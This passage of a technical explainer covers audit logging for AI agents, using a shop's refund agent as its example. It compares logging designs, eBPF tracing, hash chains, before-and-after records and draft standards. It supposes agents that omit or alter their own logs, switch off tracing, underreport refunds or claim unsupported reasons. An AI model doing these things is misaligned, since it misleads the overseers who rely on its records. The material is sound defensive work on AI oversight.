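| The operating system | Programs started, files opened and network connections | The meaning of these events, and changes on other computers |

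The software running the model has access to the most information about the agent's work, but it often runs on the same computer as code that the agent wrote. LogAct limits the risk by letting each component add only certain types of entry. The component that executes commands can log results but cannot forge a checker's vote. The log still relies on that component to report what it did. Balakrishnan and colleagues built three versions of LogAct, and only one separates this component from the one that logs the intended commands.

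A tool's provider can record what it receives, whatever the agent reports. *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) proposes that users, agents and services each keep their own records, linked by a shared identifier. In one example, a user asks for a cheap flight and gets a business-class ticket that cannot be cancelled. The user's agent had contacted a booking agency's agent, which had contacted an airline's agent. With linked records from all three, the user could find out which agent departed from the request.

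The architecture does not help if a service refuses to record what happened, or if the operators of all the components collude to hide something. The shop is close to the second case because it runs both the agent and the refund tool, so an administrator with access to both could change both records. That risk is acceptable for a manager looking for the agent's mistakes, but an auditor who suspects the shop itself should ask the payment company for its records.

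*Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026), a proposed log format, warns that an agent that writes its own records could omit or alter them. The format has five levels of trust. It allows agents to record themselves at the lowest two and recommends an independent recorder at the other three, such as a gateway that all of the agent's requests pass through. A gateway can't record requests that bypass it, so the shop also has to block other routes to the refund tool.

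In another proposal, *AGTP-LOG* (Hood, 2026), the log's operator signs each record with a key that the agent does not control. A valid signature shows who signed the record and that nobody has changed it since, but not where the content came from. If the operator signs whatever the agent sends, the record is still the agent's account.

Independence also matters after the record exists. Each record in Sharif's format contains a hash of the previous one. If somebody changes "failure" to "success" in the fourth record, its hash no longer matches the one stored in the fifth. Someone who controls the whole unsigned log could recompute every later hash, so Sharif recommends storing the session's final hash in a separate system. Neither measure reveals an action that nobody recorded.

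### Tracing from the operating system

When an agent calls run_script("fix_refunds.py"), its software logs the command and the text the script returns. The operating system can also log which programs the script starts, which files it opens and which servers it contacts.

AgentSight, a tool covered in Wang and colleagues' survey, works from outside the agent's software and observes both these events and the agent's exchanges with the model. It uses eBPF, a Linux feature for attaching small programs to points in the operating system and in other software. Traffic to the model is encrypted on the network, so AgentSight places probes where programs hand over text for encryption. Other probes observe events in the operating system's kernel.

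Linking the two kinds of event could help a reviewer understand the opaque script. The trace might show the model's request to run it, followed by the script opening a customer file and contacting the payment company twice. If the agent reported only one refund, the second contact would be worth checking, although it may have been a harmless status query.

It is not always clear which agent or call produced an event, because two agents may be running on the same computer, or a program started by an earlier call may still be working in the background. Wang and colleagues note that matching each event in logs collected from outside to an agent's activity takes additional work. They found that most logging methods run inside the agent's software and that only a few combine logs from inside and outside.

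A trace also covers only the computer it runs on. If the refund tool runs on another server, the operating system can record the outgoing request and the response, but not the change to the credit. An agent with administrator rights might also be able to switch off the tracing.

The overhead depends heavily on which events the trace includes. Installing or building software can open thousands of files, so an administrator may trace only writes and network connections. This makes the log smaller, but the log then doesn't show when the agent reads customer files.

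### Three faults in the refund

In each case below, the agent calls refund(order=7714, amount=25), the credit rises from 40 to 65, and the tool returns "refunded, credit now 65".

In the first case, a bug in the tool also replaces the customer's postal address. In the second, the shop charged her only once, and the agent mistook a temporary hold on her card for another charge. In the third, the tool sends the refund email to a different customer.

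| Record | Address also changed | Order was not a duplicate | Email went to the wrong person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Page images | Yes, after decoding them | No | No |
| Row-level log | Yes | No | No |
| Operation log | Only if the address change has its own record | No | No |
| Tool call and result | No | No | No |
| Database delta | Yes | No | No |
| Statement of purpose | No | No, but it gives a claim to check | No |
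| Payment records | No | Yes | No |
| Email service's records | No | No | Yes |

The database records show that the address changed, but they don't show that the change was wrong, because the customer could have asked for it in the same message. The reviewer needs to read her message, which mentions only a duplicate charge, to recognize the fault.

Only the payment records show directly that the order was not a duplicate. However, if the agent made a tool call to look up the payments before the refund, the recorded result may show one charge and one hold.

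To find the misdirected email, the reviewer has to compare its recipient with the email address in the customer's row before the refund. If the same bug had first replaced her address and the tool had then used the new one, the recipient would match the current row, and only the before image would reveal the mistake.

### A composite record

The shop could collect the necessary evidence in one linked record. This record would identify the exact resource, such as one customer's credit, whereas a physiological record in ARIES identifies a page. The shop's record would also include the operation and the values before and after it.

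The first part describes the call:

| Field | The refund | Writer |
|---|---|---|
| Request | Customer's message: "You charged me twice for order 7714" | Support system |
| Purpose | "Return the duplicate charge on order 7714", based on payments 901 and 902 | Model, before the call |
| Operation and arguments | Call 417: refund(order=7714, amount=25) | Agent's software, before the call |
| Result | "Refunded, credit now 65" | Refund tool, through the agent's software |

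The second part describes the effects of call 417, with a row for each changed resource:

| Resource | Before | After | Writer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer 58's row | Credit 40, version 211 | Credit 65, version 212 | Database |
| Refund for order 7714 | None | 25 dollars | Database |
| Email about the refund | None | Message 3302, with its recipient | Email service |

The database should generate its entries from all the changes in the transaction. If the tool's developer chose which changes to report, a tool with the address bug would probably report only the credit, whereas a complete list also shows the changed address. The two payment numbers let the reviewer quickly check whether both charges exist, and the email's entry shows the recipient.

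The version is a number that the database increases whenever a row changes, similar to the log sequence number in a page. A reviewer can use it to check that every change is accounted for. If the refund produced version 212, the loyalty program produced 213 and the row is now at 214, one change is still unexplained.

A hash of the row can confirm its contents, but a version number is better at revealing changes. If somebody adds 10 dollars to the row and later removes them, its hash returns to the old value, while its version number is two higher. For files and other resources without version numbers, a hash may still be the best option.

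The version also shows how to undo the refund safely. If the row is still at version 212, nobody has changed it since, and the shop can restore the old value of 40. If the version is higher, the shop should subtract 25 instead.

### Cost

The refund record would take up perhaps a kilobyte, far less than the 80 kilobytes that LogAct logged in half a minute. At 1,000 refunds a day, the shop would store less than half a gigabyte a year.

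Large resources take longer to check. To hash a 10-gigabyte file before and after changing one line, a system has to read about 20 gigabytes. It can avoid this with version numbers or a file system that tracks changes. Developers also have to connect each tool to the log, which could easily be the largest part of the work.

Writing part of the record before the call causes a short delay. In Balakrishnan and colleagues' tests, running the model took most of the time even when the log was on distant servers. Checking each command with both fixed rules and a second model caused a longer delay, adding 82% to the running time, and increased the number of tokens by 13%.

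The shop does not need the full record for every action. When a call only reads data, it may be enough to log the call, its arguments and a list of the rows it read.

### Secrets in the arguments

Arguments and old values can contain passwords, card numbers or home addresses. Sharif's format keeps these out of the log by forbidding raw inputs and outputs and storing only hashes of tool arguments and responses.

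Logging only a hash of a tool call's arguments makes the log much less useful on its own. The reviewer can see that the agent called the refund tool, but not for which order or how much. The reviewer can use the hash to check a copy of the arguments kept elsewhere, but cannot recover the arguments from it if no copy remains.

Plain hashes are also a poor way to hide short arguments. If order numbers have four digits and refunds are at most 100 dollars, counted in cents, there are about 10,000 × 10,000 = 100 million combinations of order and amount. An ordinary computer can hash them all within minutes and find the one that matches the logged hash.

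It is better to keep the arguments in a separate store with stricter access. The log would hold a hash of them computed with a secret key, so outsiders could not check guesses against it. Sharif allows raw data to be stored separately and linked by the record's identifier, and Kühlewind and Birkholz suggest encrypting sensitive content for a particular auditor.

A customer may also be entitled to have her data erased. Sharif's format then replaces the record with a "tombstone" that contains the old record's hash and the reason for the deletion. The rest of the log can still be checked, but an employee could misuse the procedure to remove an awkward record. The reviewer should therefore check who requested each deletion.

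### Services that reveal no state

For a refund to the customer's card, the record can contain the payment company's transaction number and the status of the order when the shop asked. If the company provides neither, the field should contain "unavailable" rather than be left empty, because an empty field could also mean that nothing changed or that the logging failed.

The reviewer can look for traces elsewhere, such as in the shop's bank statement. A missing state then weakens the evidence about that refund, but the rest of the record is still useful.

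### Reviewers' limited time

At two minutes each, reading the records of 1,000 refunds would take 33 hours a day. Programs therefore have to do most of the comparisons. For each refund, a program could check that:

- the credit rose by the amount in the call;
- no other column in the customer's row changed;
- the payment records contain two matching charges;
- the recipient of the email matches the address on file before the refund.

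If 2% of refunds failed one of these checks, a person would have 20 cases to read, or about 40 minutes of work. The checks find only faults that somebody anticipated, so the person should also read a random sample of refunds that passed.

A program can check the purpose more easily if the agent chooses it from a fixed list of reasons, such as "duplicate charge" or "late delivery", and adds a short explanation. The chosen reason determines which records the program looks up. An agent might choose "goodwill" whenever it has no evidence for the other reasons, so the shop should limit goodwill payments or watch how often they occur.

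### Comparison with published formats

Sharif's format and the architecture by Kühlewind and Birkholz are individual Internet-Drafts, which are working documents submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the body that develops internet standards. Such drafts are valid for at most six months and have no formal standing as standards. The current versions date from August and September 2026. In May, Kühlewind (2026), in *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*, requested a meeting about forming an IETF working group on the subject.

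OpenTelemetry, an open-source project for monitoring software, defines common names for the data that programs log. Its basic unit is the *span*, a record of one operation, such as a call to a model. OpenTelemetry's example of a recorded conversation includes a tool call's identifier, name, arguments and result.

These conventions are not final either. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026) reports that the project moved its generative AI conventions into a separate repository in June 2026. On August 21, the repository still marked them as "Development" and had no official release. Names can change between versions. For example, Greptime (2026) notes that `gen_ai.provider.name` replaced `gen_ai.system` in version 1.37. A reviewer who searches several months of logs may have to look for both names.

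The table compares the composite record with these formats and with the criteria in Wang and colleagues' survey of agent logging. The entries for the architecture come mostly from its examples, whose field names are placeholders.

| Composite record | Agent Audit Trail | Auditing architecture | OpenTelemetry | Survey criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact resource | Tool, optionally its server | Target service | Tool | None |
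| Operation and arguments | Tool name, hash of arguments | Operation, no arguments | Tool name and arguments | Inputs and results |
| Result | Outcome, hash of response | In the service's own record | Result | Inputs and results |
| State before and after | Not for changed resources | Only for permissions | Not in the example tool call | Only for agents and workflows |
| Writer | Named if it is not the agent | Planned | Agent's name and version | Logging from inside or outside the agent |
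| Purpose and request | Optional hashes of input and reasoning | Link to the user's request | Conversation history | Reasoning |

The largest gap in these formats is that they leave out the state of the changed resource, so a log in any of them could describe the refund call completely without showing that the customer's address had also changed. The shop can close this gap by recording the call's number in the database transaction, for example with PostgreSQL's function for adding messages to its log. A reviewer could then start from call 417 and find every row it changed.

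The composite record should also borrow from Kühlewind and Birkholz's format, which records what the agent had permission to do at the time, when that permission expires and every change to it. With this information, a reviewer could tell whether a manager approved the refund before or after the agent paid it. By contrast, the company TinyFish points out that OpenTelemetry's fields for identifying an agent show which software ran but not who authorized it to act.

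Even a shared format can be misread. In Sharif's format, "success" means that the agent had permission to proceed if the record was written before the action, and that the action worked if it was written afterwards. A program that counted every "success" as a completed refund would count some refunds twice and include others that the agent had permission to make but never made. Wang and colleagues warn more generally that records with the same structure do not necessarily have the same meaning.
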